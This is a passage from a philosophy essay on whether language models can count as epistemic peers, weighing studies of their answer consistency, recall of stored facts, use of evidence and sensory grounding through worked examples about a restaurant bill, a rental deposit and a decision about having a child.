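| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 80.6% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 94.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 94.0% | 70.0% |

On at least 24% of the mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 was right on the original wording and wrong on some other wording. This figure makes the model seem less reliable than it is, because every extra wording adds another chance of error. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each of ten wordings would get all ten right only about 74% of the time. All three models are also far less capable than the best ones of late 2026.

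Some of these changes might have happened even if the wording had stayed the same. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) asked models the same questions from the American law school entrance exam five times each. On an official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 97.4% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4 did so on 94.8%. When the leading models made a mistake on this test, they repeated it in all five answers. On a functional account, a wrong answer that comes back every time looks more like a false belief than a random error. These figures come from different models and questions, so subtracting them from the figures in the table wouldn't isolate the effect of rewording.

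Other studies found that rewording had less effect. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that rewording science questions lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points, although some rewordings turned a wrong answer into a right one. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about what to deal with first and found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices. But it compared overall rates, which would stay the same if equal numbers of answers flipped in each direction.

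Two answers can also score as highly similar when their verdicts differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave open-ended prompts to 42 models. A model's answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.821, and its answers to different wordings averaged 0.781. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), the two models answered 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times each and scored 0.932 and 0.968 out of 1 for repeatability. Scores like these mostly reflect whether two texts cover the same topics, so "the colony will survive" and "the colony will not survive" could score as very similar.

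People are not perfectly coherent either, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, so an occasional inconsistent answer doesn't rule out belief. It makes more sense to ask whether a model has a belief about a particular question than whether it has beliefs in general. If it answers $45 however Ana phrases the question, and uses that figure when she asks for the table's total, then on a functional account it has something close to a belief that she can disagree with. If the answer changes when she writes "divide" instead of "split", it has no settled view, and she should consider the range of its answers.

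### Changing the concept or modelling a person

Hauswald avoids the dispute about belief by changing the definition of an epistemic authority. On the standard definition, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does. If models have no beliefs, they know nothing and can't be authorities, yet people rely on them much as novices rely on experts. According to Mizrahi, Hauswald sees three options: deny that models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or revise the definition. On his revised definition, a person defers to a model when she takes its outputs to be signs of the truth strong enough for her to adopt the view they suggest.

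Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this makes a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age, since they are a reliable sign of it. Bell also doubts that new definitions help much in practice. Someone who gets conflicting advice from two AI systems still has to work out which to trust, and calling both authorities doesn't help her decide.

Bell's alternative is to leave the definitions alone and model an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. Chemists do something similar when they use wooden balls and sticks to study atoms and bonds. Adapting the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, Bell says that the comparison is a good guide when it meets three conditions:

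1. The person and the AI system share observable features, such as a track record.
2. In the person's case, those features produce or justify the thing one wants to know about, such as whether the person deserves deference.
3. No known difference between the two breaks that connection.

Someone choosing between two human advisers would look at their track records, their biases and whether other advisers agree, because these bear on who is likely to be right. The same evidence bears on whether an AI system is likely to be right. Bell lists belief and sincerity among the things AI systems lack, but lacking them doesn't affect this choice. Using the same method, Ana would ask how much she would change her mind if a person with the model's record had told her $45.

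### A thermometer that contradicts an estimate

A thermometer is a useful test of both proposals because, like Christensen's two watches, it has no beliefs. Ana guesses that the room is warmer than 20°C, and the thermometer reads 17°C. On 100 earlier occasions, her guess and the thermometer fell on opposite sides of 20°C, and a laboratory instrument later showed that the thermometer was right 95 times. If nothing is unusual today, she should be 5% confident that the room is warmer than 20°C. If the thermometer had been right only 50 times, she should be 50% confident, as with Ben.

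The thermometer can show that Ana is wrong, but it doesn't disagree with her, because it has no opinion about the room. It has no confidence to lower in response to her guess, so the two can't be in a dispute in which both sides ought to reconsider.

Hauswald's definition correctly implies how far Ana should move her estimate, but it also makes the accurate thermometer an authority. Bell's method implies the same shift without making the thermometer an authority. Ana can treat the thermometer as a very accurate informant when she decides how much weight to give its reading, because only its record matters for that. She can't do so when she asks whether it should move towards her estimate, because it has no belief to revise. But Bell's method only works if one already knows which differences matter, so it can't settle whether the lack of belief matters and thus whether peerhood requires belief.

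Unlike a thermometer, a language model can respond to objections. Ana can ask how it got $45, point out that it left a drink off the bill, and see whether its answer changes. It may also find a mistake in her working. She can learn from this exchange which of them went wrong, even if she never decides whether the model believed its first answer.

### Definitions that survive without belief

Elga's definition needs only a small change to cover a model without beliefs. Ana can count a model as a peer if she thinks that, when its answer conflicts with hers, each is equally likely to be wrong. This requires answers that can be true or false, but nobody has to believe them. The definition of accuracy peers needs a similar change, from "accurate beliefs" to "accurate answers". Pasnau's appeal to expected reliability can also cover such a model, since Ana can estimate how often a source will be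 right without knowing whether it has a mind.

On these definitions, the cheap thermometer is also Ana's peer about the temperature. Anyone who finds this absurd can reserve the word "peer" for believers and call the thermometer an equally reliable source. Ana should adjust her confidence by the same amount either way. But if the model has no beliefs, only Ana can lose confidence, whereas both diners can in the restaurant case.

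Definitions of a peer that list a thinker's qualities would need revision to apply to a model without beliefs. Honesty, which is on Gutting's list, involves saying what one believes, so such a model can be neither honest nor dishonest. Kelly's definition includes thoughtfulness, which requires thought. Gelfert requires peers to be comparably aware of the limits of their knowledge, and a model that believes nothing has no knowledge to be aware of, even if it prints "70% sure" before answers that are right 70% of the time. Hila (2025) distinguishes two kinds of justification. Models come close to having the first, which depends on whether a source reliably passes on truths, but they lack the second, which depends on being able to reflect on one's reasons. The definitions that still apply to a model without beliefs do so because they require only the first kind.

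Kelly's evidence condition is harder to classify. A person is familiar with a study if she knows what it found, and a model without beliefs can't be familiar with it in that sense. But such a model could meet a looser version of the condition, which would require only that the study affect the model's answers as good evidence should.

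## What a language model has as evidence

Elena is moving out of her flat and wants to know whether her landlord, Mr Foster, will return her $1,200 deposit in full. She puts the chance at 30%, and a language model puts it at 80%. The model has learned from a vast amount of writing about tenancy law and deposit disputes, none of it about Foster. Elena knows almost nothing about the law, but she has rented from Foster for four years.

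A language model and the person it is answering don't have the same evidence, but their evidence might still be equally good. That depends partly on what counts as the model's evidence, which could be everything its developers trained it on or only the part that affects its answer.

### How much text a model learns from

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained both versions of its V4 model, released in April 2026, on more than 32 trillion tokens, or about 24 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. A person who hears 20,000 words a day and reads for two hours at 250 words a minute takes in 50,000 words a day, or about 1.5 billion in eighty years. DeepSeek's training text is about 16,000 times that amount. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training sets contain tens of trillions of words.

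The ratio is rough, because tokens vary in length. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a training run of 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would come to more than 15 trillion in other models' tokens, since Motif's can span several words. Much of the text also has little to do with questions like Elena's. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), about half of the training text for Meta's Llama 3 was general knowledge, and most of the rest was mathematics, reasoning and code. If only half of DeepSeek's text counted, it would still fill 8,000 lifetimes. The comparison leaves out what a person sees and feels, which may be evidence of another kind.

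### From training text to an answer

A fact about deposits could be part of the model's evidence in at least four senses:

- **Training text:** the fact appeared in the text that developers used to adjust the weights.
- **Recall:** the model can produce the fact when someone asks for it.
- **Use:** the fact affects the answer that the model is giving now.
- **Context:** the fact is in the context window, because the user typed it or a search program found it.

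Models can recall much less than they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article up to the point where the fact appeared and having it supply the missing detail. They checked whether it could recall the fact by removing the article and asking four questions, two in each direction. For example, they might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and also which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

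GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. When the models could reason at length before answering, the share they couldn't recall fell to 11–12%. The scoring explains some of the gap, since a fact counted as stored if the model passed one of two tests, but counted as recalled only if it passed all four recall tests. But the scoring doesn't explain why rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, yet it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. A model could therefore have an obscure local rule about deposits stored in its weights and still fail to recall it when Elena asks.

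Two models trained on similar amounts of text can also recall very different amounts. Before post-training, the smaller version of DeepSeek V4 correctly answered 30.1% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. The larger version, which has nearly six times as many weights, correctly answered 55.2%. So knowing the size of a training set gives Elena little idea of what a model can recall.

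A model may fail to use a fact it can recall. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, built a test called ECHOQA to measure this. They first questioned each model and kept only the facts it got right. They then asked it a new question that depended on one of those facts, and gave it text that contradicted the fact, was irrelevant to it, or supplied the other information the model needed. In the last case, a model that knew the Earth was round might read that "Z-man" was born on Earth, and then have to give the shape of the planet he was born on.

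On scientific questions, all six models failed to use their own knowledge in more than 60% of cases. Supplying relevant text sometimes made the results worse. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 36% of one set of scientific questions with no text, and to 60% with text containing half of the information it needed. Cheng and colleagues suspect that post-training is responsible, because its examples teach models to answer either from a supplied text or from memory, and seldom to combine the two.

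These tests date from October 2024, and even then the strongest model, o1-preview, did much better than the others when the text was irrelevant. Newer studies suggest that the problem persists in some settings and is small in others. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), when a supplied text contradicted what the models had learned, four of the five followed the text in 94–100% of cases. That isn't always a mistake, since the text may be more up to date than the model.

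Whether a model uses its knowledge can also depend on instructions the user never sees. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), researchers told six models to answer only from supplied facts and then supplied none. The models scored 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.299 on the same questions under a looser instruction. Because they were following instructions, the low score doesn't show that they had forgotten anything. If Elena uses a chatbot on a letting agency's website, the agency may likewise have told it to answer only from the agency's documents.

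Searching for information seems to do less harm. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), eleven models answered chemistry questions with and without a search system. When they searched, they got wrong an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory, ranging from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. These rates are probably far below 60% because the search system looked for helpful text, whereas Cheng and colleagues chose text that was incomplete, irrelevant or false. Their 60% is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model fails to use correct information from memory in ordinary use.

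The chemistry study also shows that models can fail to use evidence in the context window. On average they answered 37% of the questions correctly from memory, 69% when given exactly the passages they needed, and 81% when they searched step by step. GPT-4o's score with those passages rose from 56% to 78% when the researchers told it to reason step by step, so it had often failed to make good use of sufficient evidence. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, lists leaving out data given in the supplied materials as one type of error. Lack of background knowledge would explain few of the errors, since the best recent models answered about 93–95% of the background questions correctly.

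### Why more text need not mean better evidence

If a legal advice site gets the deadline for returning deposits wrong and 500 other sites copy it, the model's training text contains the mistake 501 times. The copies add no evidence for the wrong deadline, because they all depend on the first site. They may still make the wrong deadline easier for the model to recall, since models recall popular facts better than rare ones. A model can therefore be most fluent about the claims people repeat most, whether or not they are well supported.

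Developers also repeat text on purpose when they have too little of it. *Arkios* (2026) describes an English and Nepali model whose developers could find only about 4.18 billion tokens of usable public text in Nepali, so they trained the model on it several times. The whole collection is at most a few times what one person reads and hears in a lifetime. Repetition can help a model learn a text more thoroughly, but it can't supply facts about Nepali tenancy law that the text leaves out. Other languages have a milder shortage. English made up 73–90% of the training mixture for the model described in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), depending on the stage of training. If Elena rents in Kathmandu, a model may have far more information about tenants' rights in California than about her own.

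Most of what people know about their landlords never reaches a training set. DeepSeek (2026) says that it trains on public internet material and licensed data, and that it screens out personal information as far as it can. Foster's former tenants probably complained about him to friends and neighbours rather than on public websites. If one of them did name him online, the screening might have removed the complaint. Developers can't fill these gaps by filtering out errors and duplicates.

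A model's training text also ends at some date. According to *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was in use in mid-2026 with a documented knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Suppose Elena's state shortened its deadline for returning deposits from 30 days to 14 in March 2025. Such a model would give her the old deadline if it worked from memory, while she might know the new one from a single newspaper article. The model could correct its answer if it ran a search and used what it found.

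### Three accounts of having evidence

As King quotes them, Kelly writes of peers' "familiarity" with the evidence, Christensen of their "exposure" to it, and Elgin of the evidence they "have". The choice of word hardly matters for two diners looking at a bill, but it does for Greta, a retired housing lawyer who read thousands of deposit cases during her career and has forgotten most of them.

If encountering something is enough to have it as evidence, Greta's evidence includes every case she ever read, and the model's includes its entire training set, which is far more. But a case that left no trace on Greta's thinking can't support her present opinion. Some forgotten cases did leave a trace. For example, she may be wary of a clause in a lease because of a dispute she can no longer name. Similarly, training text can change a model's weights, and so its answers, even if the model can't reproduce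 the text.

A stricter account counts only the evidence one can recall. Greta then lacks the cases she has forgotten, and the model lacks whatever it has stored but can't retrieve. The boundary between what can and can't be recalled is blurry for both of them. Greta might remember a case after five minutes' thought, and Calderon and colleagues compare the effect of letting a model reason first to a person recovering a word from the tip of the tongue. In their tests, models built for reasoning used it to recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. On this account, a model therefore has more evidence when its user lets it think for longer, just as Greta does when she has more time to think.

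On the strictest account, a person or model has only the evidence it is using. This comes closest to what Elena cares about, since a statute that didn't affect the model's answer gives her no reason to trust that answer. But on this account, no one can overlook their own evidence. If Greta remembers the statute and carelessly ignores it, she has judged badly, and it would be strange to excuse her by saying she lacked the evidence. The same goes for a model that can state the law when asked but doesn't apply it when reading a lease.

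The recall account therefore seems the best fit for the evidence condition, if it allows a reasonable amount of time and prompting. It should also cover whatever is in the context window, as Greta's evidence includes the documents she has just read. It should not cover everything the model could find by searching, since an unopened web page is like an unread book on Greta's shelf. On this account, failing to use evidence one has counts against one's reliability, which is a separate condition.

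### How sharing evidence narrows the gap

Elena and the model can tell each other what they know. Whitaker (2020), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, quotes the philosopher Michael Bergmann's description of "full disclosure", in which each side tells the other all the relevant evidence it can think of. The effect is easiest to follow in odds. The model's 80% is odds of 4 to 1 that Foster will return the deposit in full, and Elena's 30% is odds of 3 to 7. New evidence should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if Foster is going to return the deposit, divided by how probable it would be if he isn't:

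new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Elena tells the model that the last two tenants left the flat clean and that Foster kept both their deposits. Suppose this history is eight times as likely if he will keep some of her money as if he will return it all. The likelihood ratio is then 1/8, so the model's odds should fall from 4:1 to 1:2, or about 33%. Elena learns from the model that a court can order a landlord to pay double any amount he wrongly keeps. Suppose this makes her raise her odds by half, from 3:7 to 4.5:7, or about 39%. The gap between them has shrunk from 50 percentage points to about 6, although neither has deferred to the other's opinion.

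A real model may not weigh Elena's evidence this carefully. Models often follow whatever text they receive, so its estimate might fall because she sounded pessimistic. She can check by starting a new conversation and mentioning only that a neighbour once found Foster rude. If the estimate falls just as far, the model is not distinguishing strong evidence from weak. The model also has only her side of the story. Perhaps five earlier tenants got their money back and never mentioned it, because people are more likely to talk about a landlord who cheated them. A good adviser would ask how she came to hear about those two.

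Suppose she pastes in her lease, which says that Foster may keep the deposit "at his discretion", and a statute makes such clauses void. The model might answer from the lease and leave out the statute, even though it could have told her about the statute a minute earlier. Cheng and colleagues found this problem. She can reduce the risk by asking the model to set out the law before it considers the lease. In ECHOQA, models relied more on their own knowledge when instructed to state it first, though they still fell well short of using all of it.

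Elena cannot share all her evidence with the model, however long they talk. Over four years she has formed an impression of Foster from how he reacted to late repairs and from his tone when she gave notice. She has forgotten many of the incidents behind that impression, and the model cannot hear his tone from her description.

Elena can't inspect all of the model's evidence either. The model can cite the statute, but its estimate of how landlords usually behave comes from many small adjustments to its weights, and it can't list the texts that produced them. If she asks for its sources, it may find pages that support the estimate but weren't the basis for it. Whitaker thinks that whether such private evidence justifies keeping a view depends partly on how confident the person is in that evidence and in the other party being a peer. The 6 points that still separate Elena from the model could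 be a reasonable difference based on private evidence.

The exchange also shows why the amount of text doesn't determine who has better evidence. Two stories about Foster lowered the model's estimate by 47 points, while another trillion words about deposits in general would hardly have changed it. At the start, Elena had better evidence about whether Foster would pay, and the model had better evidence about whether the clause in her lease was valid.

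## Whether lived experience is evidence that text cannot supply

Hannah is 34, has no children and is deciding whether to have one. Her sister Ines has two. A language model has learned from the writing of a great many parents and has never been one. Hannah trusts Ines more than the model because Ines has "been through it", which could mean any of three things:

- **Facts:** Ines knows things she has never written down, such as how her employer treated her after maternity leave.
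- **What it is like:** Ines knows how it feels to hold her own newborn, and a description may not convey this to someone who has never done it.
- **Trained judgment:** Ines can tell a hungry cry from a tired one, because she has heard thousands of cries and usually found out what the baby wanted.

Unwritten facts, like what Elena knows about her landlord, give Ines an advantage only until she mentions them. Knowing what something is like and having trained judgment could give her a lasting advantage, but only on questions where they affect who is right.

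### What Mary learns when she sees red

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees one. Jackson thought she would obviously learn what it is like to see red, and concluded that there are facts beyond the physical ones.

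Jackson later gave up this argument, and other philosophers dispute what Mary gains. David Lewis held that she gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine red, but no new information. If he is right, Mary's evidence about colour was already complete, and she could have met Kelly's evidence condition without leaving the room. On Jackson's 1982 view, she lacked a fact that she could not have learned by reading.

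On either account, Mary could answer most questions about colour before she left. She would know that fire engines match ripe tomatoes and that orange lies between red and yellow. Language models can pick up facts like these too. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites research in which text-only models arranged colour words to match how people see the colours. Mary would be at a disadvantage on only a few questions, such as whether an unlabelled pencil is red when she has no instrument to test it.

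### Pain and direct acquaintance

Some experiences seem to settle a question regardless of what anyone else thinks. In *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, Bogardus (2009) imagines a neuroscientist who has linked two people's brains so that they have the same bodily sensations. Suppose Hannah and a stranger are linked this way, and over many trials they have been equally good at reporting what they feel. If they disagree about whether a faint, brief sensation was a pain or an itch, they should give each other's reports equal weight. But if Hannah feels agony and the stranger reports no pain, Hannah should hardly change her mind.

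Bogardus explains the difference by distinguishing what we know through reports from what we know by direct acquaintance. Hannah relies on introspection to detect the faint sensation, much as she would rely on a thermometer, but she is directly aware of the agony. She can reason that if the stranger lacks this awareness, she has evidence the stranger doesn't have. If the stranger shares it, then either they don't really disagree or the stranger's judgment has failed. In any of these cases, the two are not peers in a real disagreement.

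Bogardus treats the $450 restaurant bill in the same way. Ana simply sees that a share can't exceed the total, so Bogardus thinks she should keep her view even if Ben has made the same check and finds her answer as absurd as she finds his. Christensen's explanation, that Ben probably skipped the check, doesn't cover that case.

By this reasoning, Hannah can ignore a model if it outputs that she is not in pain. But direct acquaintance covers very little. If her side hurts and she thinks she has pulled a muscle, while the model's diagnosis is appendicitis, she is certain of the pain but may be a poor judge of its cause. People can also be wrong about what they "just see". A father may feel that he just sees his son is lying, and if that feeling were enough, he could dismiss anyone who disagreed. The argument is safest where a mistake is barely conceivable, as with agony or very simple arithmetic.

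Some philosophers think that private evidence extends much further. Whitaker quotes Peter van Inwagen's claim that some evidence is "not exportable", and compares the sense that evidence supports a conclusion with the way things look to us. On Whitaker's account, both give a belief some initial support, which other evidence can still defeat. It seems reasonable to treat the father's hunch this way, as some evidence that he should give up if the son's story checks out.

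### Trained perception

Ines's ear for her baby's cries gives her an advantage that she can't pass on by describing it. *Epistemic Peerhood and Standpoint Theory* argues that such gaps can exist even between two people who are equally familiar with the evidence, equally intelligent and equally free from bias, so that one is more likely to be mistaken than the other. They would be peers by Kelly's definition but not by Elga's.

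Suppose Ines correctly identifies the reason for 80 out of 100 babies' cries, and a model working from her typed descriptions identifies 50. She is clearly the better judge here, because a description like "high and broken" leaves out most of what she hears. But the model's disadvantage comes from lacking the sound and the practice, and developers could supply both by training a model on recordings labelled with what each baby turned out to want. Practice improves a person's judgment only if she finds out when she was wrong. Someone who has interviewed job applicants for thirty years without learning how the rejected ones did elsewhere may have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

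### Social position and the community model

Feminist standpoint theory holds that people's social position affects what they can find out. It grew out of Marxist ideas about the viewpoint of the working class, and its leading authors include Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and Patricia Hill Collins. They argue that members of marginalised groups often understand the arrangements that disadvantage them better than others do, because they deal with those arrangements daily and also have to know how the dominant group sees things.

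It is hard for people from different social groups to be peers on questions tied to social position. Suppose Ines thinks that her firm quietly passes over women who return from maternity leave, while her colleague Jonas thinks that it promotes on merit. They have different evidence, because managers treat them differently. Requiring only roughly equal competence doesn't help much, since Ines has learned from experience to notice slights that Jonas misses, and he may also discount what women tell him. Each of them also belongs to many groups. If peers must match in gender, class, race and age, hardly anyone has a peer on such questions.

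One response is to accept that Ines is the better judge. Peers have equally good evidence and cognitive skill, and *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* defines the advantage of marginalised people as having better evidence or better skill.

Another response keeps Ines and Jonas as peers by treating evidence as something a community shares. On this community model, peers must be roughly equal in relevant ability, intellectual virtue, and practical access to a common pool of evidence, which includes other people's accounts of their experiences. A man could then be a mother's peer on a question about childbirth if he has listened to what mothers say about it. Being able to look up their accounts isn't enough, because by that standard almost everyone would share almost all evidence.

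The community model also allows unequal weights when a dispute concerns marginalisation and one party has lived through it. Suppose Ines is 90% confident that the firm passes over mothers and Jonas is 30% confident. Equal weights would move both to 60%. If Ines's view gets three times the weight of his, both should end at 75%.

This is good advice for Jonas if women in Ines's position are more often right about such things, but calling them peers is odd. On Elga's definition, she is his superior on this question if he should expect her to be right in most of their disagreements. The community model does avoid treating Jonas as a mere novice. He may have seen promotion records that Ines hasn't, and if they show that mothers do as well as everyone else, she should change her mind.

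The community model applies only partly to a language model. A language model has probably learned from far more women's accounts of returning to work than Jonas has heard, so it may have better access to the common pool than he does. It is less clear that it can have intellectual virtues, but Jonas could test it for the failing that matters most here, giving a woman's complaint less weight than a man's. He could enter the same complaint twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's, and compare the responses.

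A model has no experience of its own, so it never benefits from the rule that gives extra weight to people who have lived through something. In a dispute about Ines's firm, the same model's opinion might therefore deserve more weight than Jonas's and less than Ines's.

### Judging from other people's accounts

People often judge well about things they have never lived through. A surgeon who has never had appendicitis is better at recognising it than most people who have. Historians born long after a war can use testimony and records to learn more about its course than the soldiers who fought in it knew. A language model is trained on testimony from millions of people. Ines has given birth twice, but the model has learned from accounts of easy births, dangerous births and births that ended in grief.

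Research on blindness suggests that testimony can replace much of experience, but not all of it. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which people blind from birth had learned about the shape, texture and size of things from descriptions and inference. But in one of these studies, they found it much harder than sighted people did to sort animals by colour.

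Even so, people who learn from testimony have related experiences to help them understand it. If Ines says that labour felt like the worst cramps of her life, Hannah remembers her own cramps and imagines something worse. As far as anyone knows, a model has never felt anything, so it can't do this. It can still learn that women who describe their pain this way often ask for pain relief, and predict that Ines will too. Its lack of experience would put it at a disadvantage only on questions where such patterns in text are a poor substitute for having felt something similar.

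### How well models describe sensory experience

Researchers call the connection between words and the things people see, touch and do "grounding". *Language writ large* holds that models completely lack the sensory and bodily grounding that people have. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes a test of whether this lack matters: if grounded and ungrounded systems show no measurable difference in how they represent concepts, there is little basis for saying that it does.

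*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did find differences. The study used about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the rating scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or how easy to imagine something is. Six covered the senses, for instance how strongly people experience a flower by smelling it, and five covered actions with different parts of the body. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images.

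They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no credible evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for bodily action. The six for the senses and bodily action all involved GPT-4.

Even the weaker results show that the models had learned a lot from text. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported how well the models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order. GPT-4's median correlation was 0.77 on the general scales and 0.57 on the sensory and action scales. GPT-3.5, which was trained without images, scored 0.64 and 0.35.

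People also agree with each other less about action than about the senses. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, asked 283 students to rate words in sentences. On average, one student's ratings correlated with everyone else's at 0.64 for the senses and about 0.5 for action. This could explain some of the models' low correlations on action, but not the 2 out of 20 result, because that comparison already used agreement between people as its standard.

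People's ratings also draw partly on language. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that people acquire concepts through both the senses and language. For example, most people who can say how a volcano looks and sounds have never stood near one.

### Whether training on images helps

If models do badly on sensory questions because they lack senses, training them on images should help, especially with vision. GPT-4's correlation with people on the visual scale was 0.76, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues found that correlations improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many ways besides image training, so this is only suggestive.

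Comparing a text model with an image-trained model built on it is more informative, but the results conflict. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people could answer by imagining a sensation or movement, such as whether your elbows are above your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Across four matched pairs, the image-trained models scored an average of only 2.32 percentage points higher.

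Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, found much larger gains from image training when they gave ordinary text questions about science and common sense to matched pairs of Meta's Llama models. In the smaller pair, the image-trained model scored 77.5% and the text-only model 68.0%. In the larger pair, the scores were 85.5% and 78.8%. The gap was widest on the questions with the most concrete wording. But each image-trained model was also larger than its text-only partner, so images may not explain the whole gain.

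The detailed scores in the study by Yang and colleagues are evidence against the idea that missing senses are the main problem. On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, the best model scored 91.63% and a group of graduate students scored 88.00%. On visual questions, the best model scored 61.05% and the students 85.20%. No model could taste anything, yet the models did far better on taste than on vision, even though some had learned from images. The hardest visual questions involved tasks such as rotating a numeral or folding a shape, so the models' weakness was probably in spatial reasoning. The models were from GPT-4o's generation, and newer ones may do much better.

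Models can also improve on sensory ratings without any new sensory input. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings of English words. Its pattern of sensory similarities among words then matched people's more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the English correlation, to 0.577, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. Training on similar information in a question-and-answer format helped much less, which suggests that part of the improvement came from getting better at the rating task.

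The ratings are a kind of testimony, because they are people's reports of what they experience. So testimony closed much of the gap without giving the model a sense of smell or touch. But even a model that matched people's ratings perfectly would be in Mary's position. It could output the fact that people experience roses mainly through sight and smell, and still not know what a rose smells like.

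Newer models still differ from people in how they answer open-ended questions about words. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models rated nouns on scales such as emotion, touch and movement, the best model's average correlation with people was 0.76, against an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. When asked what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, the models gave more word associations than people do and mentioned feelings and inner states less often. On this task the best correlation was 0.37, against about 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models did not reliably do better.

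If advice follows the same pattern, a model that Hannah asks about parenthood in general might say too little about how it feels, even though it could answer well if she asked directly. This is a guess, because the study tested single words rather than advice. Hannah can guard against the problem by asking what parents say about loneliness, boredom and joy.

### Whether to have a child

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what having a child will be like for them until they have one, and that having one may change what they care about. They therefore can't make the decision in the usual way, by imagining each future and picking the one they prefer. Paul suggests that they could instead ask whether they want to discover what life with a child is like, whatever it turns out to be.

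Paul's argument gives Hannah no advantage over the model, since she has never been a parent either. It does give Ines an advantage over both, because she knows what it is like to be the mother of her own two children. But Hannah would be a different mother with a different child, so Ines's experience can't show Hannah exactly what she would feel.

Hannah's decision also depends on several questions that text can help with to different degrees:

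| Question | What text can supply | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is she to conceive within a year? | Medical studies of women her age | Her own test results, until she shares them |
| What would happen to her income and sleep? | Surveys and studies of many parents | How her employer treats mothers |
| Would she be glad afterwards? | What parents say about their lives | Regrets that parents keep to themselves |
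| What would it feel like? | Parents' descriptions | The feeling itself |

A well-informed model could judge the first two questions better than Ines, who knows a lot about two pregnancies and one employer. Ines is better placed than the model to answer the last question, though she too can only describe what she felt.

The model and Ines are more evenly matched on whether Hannah would be glad she had children. Suppose that 80% of parents like her are glad they had children, but half of the rest also say they are glad. Then 90% of these parents report being glad. A model that treats their reports as accurate will estimate Hannah's chance of being glad at 90%, which is 10 percentage points too high. Ines relies on ten friends who have told her the truth. Even if they are a random sample of parents like Hannah, the share of them who are glad will miss the true figure by about 10 points on average,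 sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

On these numbers, the model and Ines are about equally far off. Ines has heard in private what parents really think, but only from ten of them, which is too few to make her a better judge than a model that has read what thousands say. If the model also had anonymous surveys, in which parents have less reason to hide regret, it could correct its estimate and do better than Ines.

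Even if the 80% figure were accurate, Hannah's preferences might change once she had a child. Parents who say they are glad may be judging by what they came to care about after their children were born. Hannah could infer from the figure how she would probably feel afterwards, but how much weight that should have against what she wants now is a question of value.

Hannah can also look after Ines's children for a fortnight. She might learn that she copes well with broken sleep but badly with constant noise, and she could tell the model both facts. She would also have some idea of what the nights are like, which would help her understand what Ines and other parents say.

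## How reliability is compared when two parties disagree

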